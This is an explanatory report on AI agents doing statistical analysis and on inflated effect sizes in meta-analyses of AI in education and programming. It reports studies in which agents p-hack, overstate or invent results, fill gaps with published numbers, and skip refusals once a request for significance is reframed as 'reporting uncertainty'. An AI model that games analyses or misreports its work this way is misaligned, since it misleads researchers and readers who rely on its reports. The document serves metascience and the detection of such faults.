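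Specification search of this kind, also called p-hacking, is much older than AI. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the combination of how many defensible choices there are and how much it costs to try one more. Agents have cut that cost. In an experiment reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent tried 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

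One analytical choice can affect a result more than all the others combined. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents estimate yearly trends in the trading of an American stock fund. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and that choice explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Neither choice was a mistake, so an author who wanted a larger or smaller trend could have picked the measure that produced it.

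### When agents refuse to search, and when they agree

Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would search for a significant result on request. In 640 sessions, two coding agents analysed data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. The eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. The estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When the researchers asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when a prompt described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents systematically tried the possible specifications. The estimates grew most where the research design left the most choices open.

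Andrew Hall, a political economist and one of the experimenters, describes the agents as "surprisingly responsible" but easy to jailbreak, meaning the right wording got around their refusal (*AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*).

More recent agents have searched for significant results without any such trick. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 54% of cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, about the rates an analyst would get by picking the best of 15 and 41 independent tests, respectively. Exploring data for a promising pattern is fine, but it is an error to report the pattern's p-value as if it came from the only test. Some agents did correct for running several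 tests, but only for a set they had chosen after looking at the data, so the correction was too small.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary work. An agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product recommended p-hacking in a number of sessions, for example by dropping days with unfavourable readings. The team behind the agent now audits completed sessions for such recommendations.

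A more capable model can be more easily swayed by a prompt that hints at a preferred result. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated data on how hospital mergers affect prices, with a known right answer. The models most likely to find that answer under neutral wording were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most when the prompt contained such a hint. One possible reason is that a model that knows more valid methods has more ways to reach the preferred result. The models date from before March 2026, so their ranking is out of date, but there is no reason to assume that a model that is accurate on a benchmark will resist these hints.

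### Agents with opposite beliefs

Miao and colleagues gave each AI agent a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration strengthens or weakens public support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, seeing the results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. The study covered four questions, which concerned immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents were given one belief and 20 were given the opposing belief.

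On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results from the same data. On immigration, the two groups' estimates of the change in welfare support per percentage point of immigrant share differed by 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 points between human research teams with opposing views. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration and welfare attitudes were unrelated, the two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points.

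The agents' logs show that there was almost no gap in the first round. Then agents on both sides ran a simple regression and got similar negative estimates. An agent with the anti-immigration belief took this as evidence for its belief, while one with the opposite belief attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. The gap widened with each round, and again when the agents chose which result to report.

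An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics rated each of 40 analyses, and at least two of the three found no major error in 31 of them. These raters agreed with one another only weakly, so a pass is weak evidence that any single report is sound. But reports on both sides of each question passed the AI review about equally often, so the reviewers could not have told from the reports that a belief had influenced the work. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a typical paper gives, and each analysis looked reasonable by itself.

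Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the AI to find support for a hypothesis. In 4,946 runs, four models each tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets. The five prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging a search for support. The share of runs in which the model declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most skeptical one. The largest difference was on data covering 246 tasks from METR's first trial with programmers, where the hypothesis was that AI makes coding tasks take longer. Readers of research on AI and programming could therefore find opposite conclusions drawn from the same data.

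Bertran and colleagues also had a model audit the full record of every run. It rejected 23% of the runs with a neutral prompt and 57% of those with the strongest push, for faults such as invented output or an estimate of the wrong quantity. Among the runs that passed, support still depended on the prompt.

### When the verdict changes and the numbers do not

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question but got a different result. They ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 20 times each under several prompts. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policies changed some of their methods but had no detectable effect on the average estimate or the final verdict.

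Another prompt told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significant in the hypothesised direction was 19% under a neutral prompt and 26% under this one, a rise that chance could explain. But Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two of 20 under the neutral prompt. The number of Codex runs with that conclusion rose from three to five.

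Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of this to missing rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, compared with eight of 20 under the confirmatory prompt. One such rule was that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. But missing rules don't fully explain the result. Of the 20 confirmatory runs, 18 declared support and only 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also declared support. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted the rule from the plan. A rule helps only if somebody checks the conclusion against it. In one run, the agent's main specification called for a test on a combined index. When the result was not significant, the agent counted how many separate estimates were in the predicted direction and called that support.

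### Why the experiments disagree

Miao and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues drew on the same international survey, and only Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief changed the estimates. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Claude Code (Opus 4.7), Codex (GPT-5.5) |
| Beliefs compared | For and against immigration | Against immigration and none stated |
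| Analyses per run | 100, in ten rounds | Up to the agent; on average 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex under the neutral prompt |
| Estimate compared | The one the agent chose to report | The average of all its estimates |

The difference in the last row probably explains much of the conflict. If an agent runs 50 analyses and reports the most welcome one, its headline result is biased, but the average of the 50 barely changes. This can't explain the whole conflict, because the averages also diverged in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. Their agents had to search for ten rounds and could see all earlier results, so a belief had many chances to influence the next choice. Comparing two opposed beliefs also makes a gap easier to detect than comparing one belief with none. The choice of model matters less here, since Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they used Codex.

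The results from Bertran and colleagues fall in between. Telling their agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, and telling them to look for support had a large one. Their agents also p-hacked when openly encouraged to, while the agents tested by Asher and colleagues refused. The two experiments used different models and different prompt wording, so a refusal in one is poor evidence that another agent would refuse.

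Gunsilius and colleagues found the same inconsistency among current models. They gave agents data from a famous minimum wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

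Their remedy is to measure the selection in each case. Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. The researchers rerun it with the same prompt on many random subsamples of the data, and calculate:

λ = share of favourable subsamples where the agent picks the same analysis / share of all subsamples where it does

A subsample is favourable if running the analysis on it gives a p-value no higher than the original. If the agent ignores the results when it chooses, λ is 1. By Bayes' rule, the p-value that allows for the agent's choice is about λ times the reported one. With a λ of 2.42, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.07 and is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought false positives down to nearly 5%. But the method requires that nobody changed the prompt after seeing the data. If a researcher read the first result and asked for another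 version, the replay does not capture that part of the search.

### Write-ups that claim more than the results

Agents can also exaggerate a result that they obtained without search. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their write-ups, which Epoch AI could tell because it compared the gains itself. A study that relied on the agents' own reports would overestimate how well AI does research.

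Earlier systems had the same fault. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to take a research idea from hypothesis to paper with AI agents. Three of the attempts failed, and the paper lists "overexcitement" among six recurring problems. According to a news story reposted by Library Learning Space, the computer scientist Nihar Shah reported in May 2026 that two well-known AI research tools, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, had made up data and had run experiments several times but reported only the best outcome. When the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gave Claude a dataset of pure noise, it supplied a plausible explanation for every spurious finding (*The era of the statisticAIn?*). A convincing explanation in a paper's discussion section is therefore no evidence that the effect is real.

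Asking a model to be tougher can make it doubt real effects. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four kinds of result, varied the instructions, and collected 480 responses. When the summary showed a clear, genuine effect and the prompt demanded brutal criticism, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on it. With a neutral prompt, none did. When the study was too small to settle the question and the prompt asked for any sign of significance, all 30 responses were wrong, mostly because they declared a clean null result instead of saying that the data were inconclusive. Another model judged which responses were wrong, so the exact counts depend on its judgments. The prompts were also extreme, and an analyst told to look only for weaknesses will find some. Still, a harsh AI critique of a paper, like a glowing one, may mostly reflect the instructions the model was given.

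### What agents can check

Because AI agents run analyses cheaply, they make both searching and checking easy. Hall gave Claude a published study of postal voting in three American states and asked it to repeat and extend the analysis. All 12 coefficients in the main tables matched, and the whole project took under an hour, compared with several months for the original. A doctoral student then compared the work with a fully manual version and found some mistakes, though the two sets of data correlated above 0.99. OpenAI funded the series that includes Hall's essay, but the student's audit gives readers more reason for trust than most demonstrations do.

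How well an agent can reproduce a result depends on what the original researchers published. Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex try to recover 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper on immigration. With the original code, both agents matched everything except a significance marker that the paper had misprinted. With only the description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%, but they matched the exact figures about 1% of the time or less. The 2014 paper and its supplement left out four decisions about how to build the sample. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) also traced failed reproductions both to agents' errors and to papers that left out necessary details. A failed reproduction from the text alone is therefore weak evidence against a paper.

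A successful reproduction is also weak evidence if the agent knew what it was supposed to find. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers (Vaughan, *SocSci-Repro-Bench*, 2026). In some tasks the materials were not sufficient to reproduce the result, and the right answer was to say so. When a prompt encouraged the agents to look for the specification closest to the published result, both abandoned correct assessments that the analysis could not be completed and filled the gaps with numbers from the paper. With that prompt, Codex's accuracy on reproducible tasks rose from 62% to 74%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 90% to 60% (Vaughan, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, 2026).

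Agents can also run a multiverse analysis, which tries every defensible combination of analytical choices and reports all the results. Gao and Xiao divided this work among several agents. One lists the choices a published paper could have made, another rules out invalid ones before anyone sees an estimate, another runs the remaining combinations, and another checks the code. Gao and Xiao applied the procedure to ten studies from a leading management journal, for tens of dollars per paper. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten and generated 1,755 alternative estimates.

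The findings usually kept their direction when reanalysed, but often lost statistical significance. For one paper, every valid specification agreed with the published direction, but only 30% were significant. For another, 95% agreed with the published direction and only 3% were significant. Five of the ten papers contained a claim of robustness that their own data did not support. These percentages depend on which specifications the agents accepted as valid. For the paper with the 3% figure, an agent had ruled that the authors calculated their standard errors at too fine a level. An expert who disagreed with that ruling would get a different figure.

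Even if every ruling is correct, the percentage of specifications that are significant is not the probability that a finding is true. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, had Claude Code run a multiverse analysis of one of Hullman's own papers, and Claude Code summarised the outcome as this percentage. But specifications are not a random sample, so the percentage depends on which ones the agent includes. If 10 of 20 are significant and the agent adds 20 slight variations of those 10 that are also significant, the share rises from 50% to 75% with no new evidence.

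The same objection applies to Miao and colleagues' "m-value", the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents generate many analyses, so the estimate depends on the choice of agents and prompts. The m-value is still useful for spotting outliers. Among the human teams that studied immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' range.

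### What to look for in a paper

The best protection is a plan the researchers register before they or the agent see the data. It should fix the sample, the outcome, the controls, the model and the rule for deciding whether the hypothesis is supported. Fixing only the quantity of interest is not enough, since Bertran and colleagues did that for every run and the conclusions still diverged. A plan an agent writes at the start of its session offers less protection, as Claude Code's unused rules show.

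The next thing to check is the log, which should be the automatic record of commands and output, because an agent's own account of its restraint can be wrong, as GPT-6-Luna's was. If the agent ran 300 regressions and the paper reports three, the authors need to explain what happened to the other 297. Bertran and colleagues want authors to publish their prompts too, just as they would code and data. The whole conversation matters, because a single follow-up message such as "can you try without the outliers?" can affect the analysis more than the original instructions. A request to "explore the range of defensible estimates" is a warning sign only if the authors report one end of the range instead of all of it.

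Running an analysis with several different models is a better check than running it repeatedly with one. Gao and Xiao found that Opus and Sonnet, two models from the same company, each consistently favored particular measures, so 50 runs of either would mostly repeat the same choices. But models from different companies also share some habits. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, the methods Claude Code and Codex used were more similar to each other than to those of human teams. An AI review is not a sufficient check either, because written AI feedback barely changed the spread of estimates among Gao and Xiao's 150 agents.

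Even when a paper provides no log or prompts, a reader can judge the results separately from the paper's conclusions by reading the main estimate and its interval before the abstract and deciding what they would support. If the maths tutor's effect is 0.05 standard deviations with an interval from −0.11 to 0.21, the sentence "the tutor shows promise" adds no evidence.

If an agent reports a small p-value but no record of its search, a reader can roughly check the result by multiplying the p-value by the number of analyses the agent could reasonably have tried, including those it doesn't mention. With the 240 analyses in the tutor example, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes 0.024, which is still below the usual 0.05 threshold, but 0.01 becomes 2.4, which is far above it. The test is strict because overlapping analyses don't amount to 240 separate attempts, so a result that fails may still be true.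 It also accounts only for chance findings, so a biased comparison can easily pass.

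## Checking pooled effect sizes in education and programming research

Forecasters and policymakers often quote the average from a meta-analysis rather than the result of a single trial. That average can be far too high even if nobody used AI to produce it. The clearest example is a paper on ChatGPT and learning.

### The Wang and Fan meta-analysis

On 6 May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They reported that ChatGPT improved students' learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations (Hedges' g), their perception of their own learning by 0.456, and their higher-order thinking by 0.457. An effect of 0.867 would be nearly seven marks out of 35 on the science test in the Medly trial, where Medly added about 2.6.

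Readers opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). When GovTech published *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), the journal's website showed 492,000 visits and 270 citations. Wang and Fan had suggested that governments could promote ChatGPT in universities and secondary schools.

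Six days after publication, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. They found that adjusting for publication bias greatly reduced the effects and left no evidence of any benefit. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected estimate as 0.37. This is compatible with a lack of evidence if the estimate's uncertainty range includes zero.

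Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway checked the paper itself. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, they reported numerous errors in the data taken from the original studies, inconsistent reporting, and faulty analysis. After two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan settled nothing, they asked the editors to consider retracting the paper. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted*, they also pointed out that the paper's chart of results implied an average of about 0.5 for learning performance, not 0.867. If 0.5 and 0.37 are both right, miscalculation accounts for about three-quarters of the fall from 0.867 to 0.37, and publication bias for the rest.

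The list of 51 papers had problems too. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) found that it included a duplicate, a retracted paper, a paper that did not compare an experimental group with a control group, and another meta-analysis.

The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. The editor cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in its validity and conclusions, but gave no further details. The editor also said that the authors had not responded to the journal's messages. Plagiarism Today reports that the publisher confirmed the retraction was largely due to Ingebrigtsen and Lukic's critique. The editor did not blame AI for the errors, and neither did Ingebrigtsen and Lukic in their summary of them.

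A retraction does not remove a paper's results from the papers and policy reports that have already quoted them. A reader who sees an effect size of 0.87 for ChatGPT, or a claim of a "large positive impact" on learning, should check whether it comes from Wang and Fan's retracted paper.

### How selective publication inflates an average

GovTech notes that 33 of the 51 studies had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. Small studies distort a pooled effect size most when journals publish only some of them. With 30 students in each group, the standard error of an effect size is about √(2/30), or 0.26, so a positive estimate is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.51. If the true effect is 0.10, every significant positive estimate is at least five times the true effect.

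If 100 teams ran such a trial, about six would get a significant positive result. If journals published only those six, the average would be:

published average = true effect + standard error × (height of the bell curve at the cut-off / area beyond the cut-off)

The cut-off here is 1.57 standard errors above the true effect. The curve's height at that point is 0.116 and the area beyond it is 0.058, so the ratio is 2. The published average is therefore 0.10 + 0.26 × 2, or 0.62. The same calculation for other true effects gives:

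| True effect | Trials with a significant positive result | Average effect in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 6% | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 21% | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 49% | 0.71 |

The published average barely changes as the true effect rises from zero to half a standard deviation. When a literature consists of small trials that all found significant benefits, its average effect mostly reflects their sample size. Larger trials reduce the problem. With 300 students per group and a true effect of 0.10, the published average would be 0.21.

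Real journals publish some null results. If they published every significant positive result from the small trials and a fifth of the rest, the average published effect would be about 0.20, still twice the true effect. Running more trials would not help, because journals would select from them in the same way.

### How researchers adjust for missing studies

One kind of adjustment, a selection model, estimates how much less often non-significant results are published than significant ones. In the example where journals publish a fifth of non-significant results, about 25 of 100 trials appear. Six are significant and average 0.62, and the other 19 average 0.07. If each of the 19 counts five times, to represent itself and four unpublished trials like it, the overall average falls from 0.20 to about 0.10, the true value. Analysts don't know the right multiplier in advance, so they estimate it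 from the published p-values. A sharp drop in the number of studies with p-values just above 0.05 suggests that many non-significant results are missing.

Another kind uses the fact that selection inflates small studies more than large ones. Analysts fit a line relating each study's effect to its standard error, and read off the effect where the standard error would be zero, as in an infinitely large study:

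effect = adjusted effect + slope × standard error

In the strict example with a true effect of 0.10, trials with 30 students per group report an average effect of 0.62, and trials with 300 per group report 0.21. Fitting a straight line to these averages against their standard errors gives an adjusted effect of 0.02, which is too low. Using the squared standard error instead gives 0.16, which is too high. Both estimates are still much closer to the true effect than 0.62 is.

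Bartoš helped develop a method that combines selection models with these regressions and gives more weight to the models that fit the data better. It also includes models in which the true effect is exactly zero. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues analysed 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education. The adjusted average was 0.196, about a third of the unadjusted one. Its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true average with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.000 to 0.323. The lower limit probably falls exactly on zero because the models with no effect kept more than 2.5% of the probability.

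The prediction interval, which matters more to a school, ran from −1.521 to 1.908. This implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.87 between studies. If they follow a bell curve, about four in ten are negative. An effect of 1.9 would lift an average student into the top 3% of the class, and few if any ways of teaching do that. Much of the spread therefore probably comes from what the studies measured and how well they measured it, and less from how well AI teaches. The average of 0.196 is a reason to distrust claims of large general gains, but it is a poor prediction of any particular tutor's effect.

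These adjustments can fail. Small trials may have larger effects for a good reason, such as researchers giving each pupil more support, and a regression that treats the difference as bias then corrects too far. With few studies, researchers cannot tell a missing null result from one that never existed. If researchers try many analyses until one passes the 0.05 threshold, they also change the pattern of p-values that a selection model relies on.

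Adjustments of this kind don't remove an error that all the trials share. If every trial let the AI group use AI in the final test, and this added 0.30 to each result, the extra 0.30 would remain after adjustment. Adjustment also doesn't correct figures copied wrongly from the original papers.

### A larger effect in mathematics

Strohmaier and colleagues get a very different result for mathematics. Every two months, they update a living meta-analysis of trials that compare learning with and without generative AI. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies and 6,061 participants. The average effect is 0.52 (credible interval 0.32 to 0.72). Adjusting for publication bias with the method Bartoš helped to develop lowers it only to 0.50.

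The analysis gave a 96% probability that there is an effect, although the interval around the adjusted figure, 0.00 to 0.72, includes zero. The remaining 4% belongs to models with an effect of exactly zero. Because 4% is more than the 2.5% cutoff for the lower limit, that limit falls on zero, even though most of the probability lies well above it.

The evidence against publication bias is weak. The analysis started from a 50% probability of bias and ended at 27%. Thirty-seven studies may be too few to reveal it. Strohmaier and colleagues also leave out theses and unpublished reports, where null results often end up.

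On the other hand, they examine studies more closely than Wang and Fan did. When a paper contains references that do not exist or statistics that contradict each other, they ask its authors to explain and exclude the paper if they get no explanation. In the latest version they removed one study because it reported another group's data without acknowledgement, and another because they themselves had misclassified its control group. Careful selection of studies may explain part of the difference from other results, and so may the subject studied. *Evidence of Impact and Interpretational Limits of Generative AI in STEM education*, by Boolzen and colleagues (2026), covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics together. Its adjusted effect is only 0.076, according to Strohmaier and colleagues, but just four of its studies are about mathematics.

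The average of 0.52 combines quite different uses of AI:

| How the AI was used | Studies | Average effect | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to teaching by a teacher | 27 | 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Alone, with no teacher in either group | 8 | 0.21 | −0.11 to 0.55 |
| In place of a teacher | 4 | 0.09 | −0.35 to 0.52 |

A school that wants to replace a maths teacher with a chatbot should not expect the pooled effect of 0.52. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences, such as longer courses or younger pupils, may explain part of the gap. Across all 37 studies, the true effect varies widely, with a between-study standard deviation of 0.42. Cochrane's formula gives a prediction interval of about −0.4 to 1.4.

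### Programming: faster work and weaker evidence of learning

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, examined separately whether programmers produce more with AI and whether students who learn programming with AI do better in exams, two questions that people often mix. They found 23 studies published up to December 2025 and excluded those that relied on people's own opinions of their productivity.

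| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, all settings | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.58 |
| Learning, all exams | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| Learning, AI allowed in the exam | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Learning, AI not allowed in the exam | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

The productivity gain was much larger in laboratory experiments (0.73) than in companies (0.19) or open-source projects (0.01), and only the laboratory figure was statistically significant. Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained, while a working programmer also deals with old code, colleagues and quality checks. Half of the 14 productivity studies took place in a laboratory, so the overall effect of 0.33 is probably too high for everyday work with the tools of that time.

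Two tests for publication bias disagreed. Egger's test checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, and they clearly did. Trim-and-fill checks for signs that small studies with poor results are missing, and it found none. Maier and colleagues suggest that real differences between settings explain the pattern. That is plausible, since laboratory studies tend to be both smaller and more favourable to AI. But trim-and-fill can miss suppressed results when effects vary this much, so publication bias remains possible. Studies with a lower risk of bias had an average effect size of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, although chance could explain that difference.

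An effect size of 0.33 is a difference of 0.33 standard deviations, so the percentage of time saved depends on how much completion times vary. The saving is about 17% if the standard deviation is half the average time, and 33% if the two are equal. Forecasters who need a figure for time saved should take it from the individual studies.

Maier and colleagues also added the studies in date order and found that the running average stayed close to 0.33 while AI models improved. They take this as a sign that better models may not be the main source of gains. But a running average responds slowly to new results. If twelve earlier results average 0.33 and four newer ones average 0.53, the running average only rises to 0.38. The data also end before the coding agents of 2026, so they don't measure those agents' effects.

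### Scores earned with AI's help

In the programming studies, the apparent learning gain occurs only where students could use AI during the exam. A calculator would similarly raise scores on an arithmetic test. A score earned with AI measures what a student and a model can do together. That is the right measure for an employer whose staff will always have AI, but it cannot show how much the student learned. The average of 0.14 combines exams with and without AI, so it doesn't give the effect for either kind.

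Test conditions can even reverse a trend. FutureEd describes a June 2026 study by Rismanchian and colleagues of mathematics tests before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of word problems that students answered correctly fell from about 80% to about 60% in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. Scores on graphing problems did not fall in supervised tests, so a general decline in mathematical skill is a less likely explanation. FutureEd also calls the fall a 25% reduction in the odds of a correct answer, but a drop from 80% to 60% cuts the odds by more than 60%, so both figures are worth checking against the original study before quoting them.

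In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) measured the two kinds of score separately in one trial. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool. Everyone then took a short test and returned about a week later for a longer test and a second essay, all without AI.

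Students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.21 higher a week later, although the second gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). Some of the first gain may come from cheating, since more students in the AI group broke the test rules. Excluding students who admitted cheating lowers the first estimate to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later estimate doesn't have this problem.

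Contractor and Reyes used AI to help grade the essays. They averaged its scores with those of human graders who did not know which students had used AI, and also reported results using only the human scores. The main finding came from multiple-choice knowledge tests, so errors in AI grading could not have affected it.

The essays show that work done with AI can be a misleading measure of what students can do without it. Students who had AI write for them produced first essays that graders rated 1.50 standard deviations above those of the control group. A week later, without AI, their essays were rated 0.14 standard deviations below the control group's. This is weak evidence about cause, because only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten students, had AI write for them, and they chose to do so. Students who mainly asked AI for explanations kept a gain of about 0.24 standard deviations on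 the second test.

Contractor and Reyes also collected six other experiments that give better evidence on how students use AI. In these, researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards a particular way of using the same tool. In four of them, learners steered towards using AI as a tutor did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two showed no clear gain in knowledge.

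Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 14 other experiments on AI and learning, which average 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This is almost the same as the adjusted average from the 67 meta-analyses. The match is somewhat reassuring, but the 0.19 is a plain average of published and posted experiments, so selective publication could have raised it too. The 0.19 also does not contradict the −0.06 for programming exams without AI, whose interval extends to 0.24.

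### Groups that were taught differently

Even when a trial tests students without AI, researchers can misidentify the cause of a gain. If one group solves problems with ChatGPT and the other solves them with no help at all, the first group may do better because it had help. A textbook with worked answers might have helped as much. In 1983, the educational psychologist Richard Clark made this point about earlier teaching technology.

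Lawson and colleagues checked how often it applies to ChatGPT. They examined the studies behind Wang and Fan's paper and behind an earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which had reported an effect of 0.70. Two people coded every study:

| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons examined | 63 | 46 |
| Same teaching methods in both groups | 11 | 4 |
| Different teaching methods | 19 | 17 |
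| Too little information to tell | 33 | 25 |
| No clear direct measure of learning | 15 | 10 |
| ChatGPT allowed in the final test | 7 | 8 |

Where the methods differed, the difference favoured ChatGPT in 18 of 19 comparisons in the first set and 16 of 17 in the second. In one translation study, the ChatGPT group used ChatGPT to translate the test passage while the control group worked by hand. Other studies asked students how much they thought they had learned, or measured their motivation. In Wang and Fan's set, 18 comparisons found a significant benefit on a direct, unaided test, but only two of these clearly matched the groups on teaching methods, practice and study time.

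Missing information is the most common problem, but it does not prove that a comparison was unfair. Between three and 29 of the 46 comparisons in Wang and Fan's set would pass all three checks, depending on how many of the unclear cases were in fact fair. The coders also had to make difficult judgements, and their agreement was only about 60% in an early round, before they revised the categories. In *ChatGPT in Education* (2025), Weidlich and colleagues warn that such faults can make the pooled effects too low as well as too high. Here they are more likely to be too high, because the known differences in teaching mostly favoured ChatGPT.

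Whether it matters that one group got more teaching than the other depends on the decision. A trial that compared extra help from ChatGPT with no extra help is useful to a school choosing between those two options. The trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT is better than a human tutor, or whether it is especially good at teaching.

The two meta-analyses also shared 31 papers. Much of the agreement between their averages, 0.70 and 0.87, comes from counting the same studies, so the two results are not independent.

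### AI that screens studies and extracts their results

Small samples, selective publication, unfair comparisons and poorly chosen outcomes cause most of the inflation of effect sizes in research on AI and learning. Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference between studies from before and after 2023, so the problem did not begin with chatbots. Lawson and colleagues cite similar reviews of earlier technology, including one in which only 26% of comparisons between virtual reality and ordinary teaching adequately matched the methods and content.

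AI may make these faults spread faster, because it makes small trials easier to write up and meta-analyses quicker to produce. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* (Code Acts in Education), the education researcher Ben Williamson argues that researchers have rushed to combine weak studies, often with automated tools. He gives no count of the reviews that used such tools, so how much AI has contributed so far is unknown.

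Brooke Macnamara, a psychologist at Purdue University, describes a test by Jansen and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (2026). Eight models took less than an hour in total to extract hundreds of thousands of data points from thousands of studies, work that might have taken one person more than 6,500 hours. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the type of information, and it was consistently below that of the human coders, whose answers counted as correct in the test. Combining several models worked better than using one.

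Models have also had trouble judging the quality of studies. In a test by Xia and colleagues that Macnamara cites, three models were only 67% to 70% accurate at judging whether both groups had been treated the same apart from the intervention being studied. This was the models' weakest area, and Lawson and colleagues often found this kind of unequal treatment in ChatGPT research. In another test, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 57% on whether a trial had randomised properly to 97% on whether clinicians knew who was in which group. In more than half of its errors, the model had found the right passage, so asking it to quote its source would not have caught them. These were older models, and current ones are probably more accurate.

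In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns*, Thelwall (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini, an older and smaller model, assess 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Reviewers can catch retractions without a better model by looking up every included paper in a database of retractions, which would have caught the retracted study in Wang and Fan's list.

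A model that screens abstracts may also miss null results more often than positive ones, because null results are often less prominent in abstracts. Suppose 60 of 100 studies have an average effect of 0.40 and the other 40 have no effect, so the true average is 0.24. If the model found 95% of the positive studies but only 70% of the null ones, the average would be 0.27. This error is small compared with the one from selective publication, which inflated an effect of 0.10 to 0.62 in the strict example.

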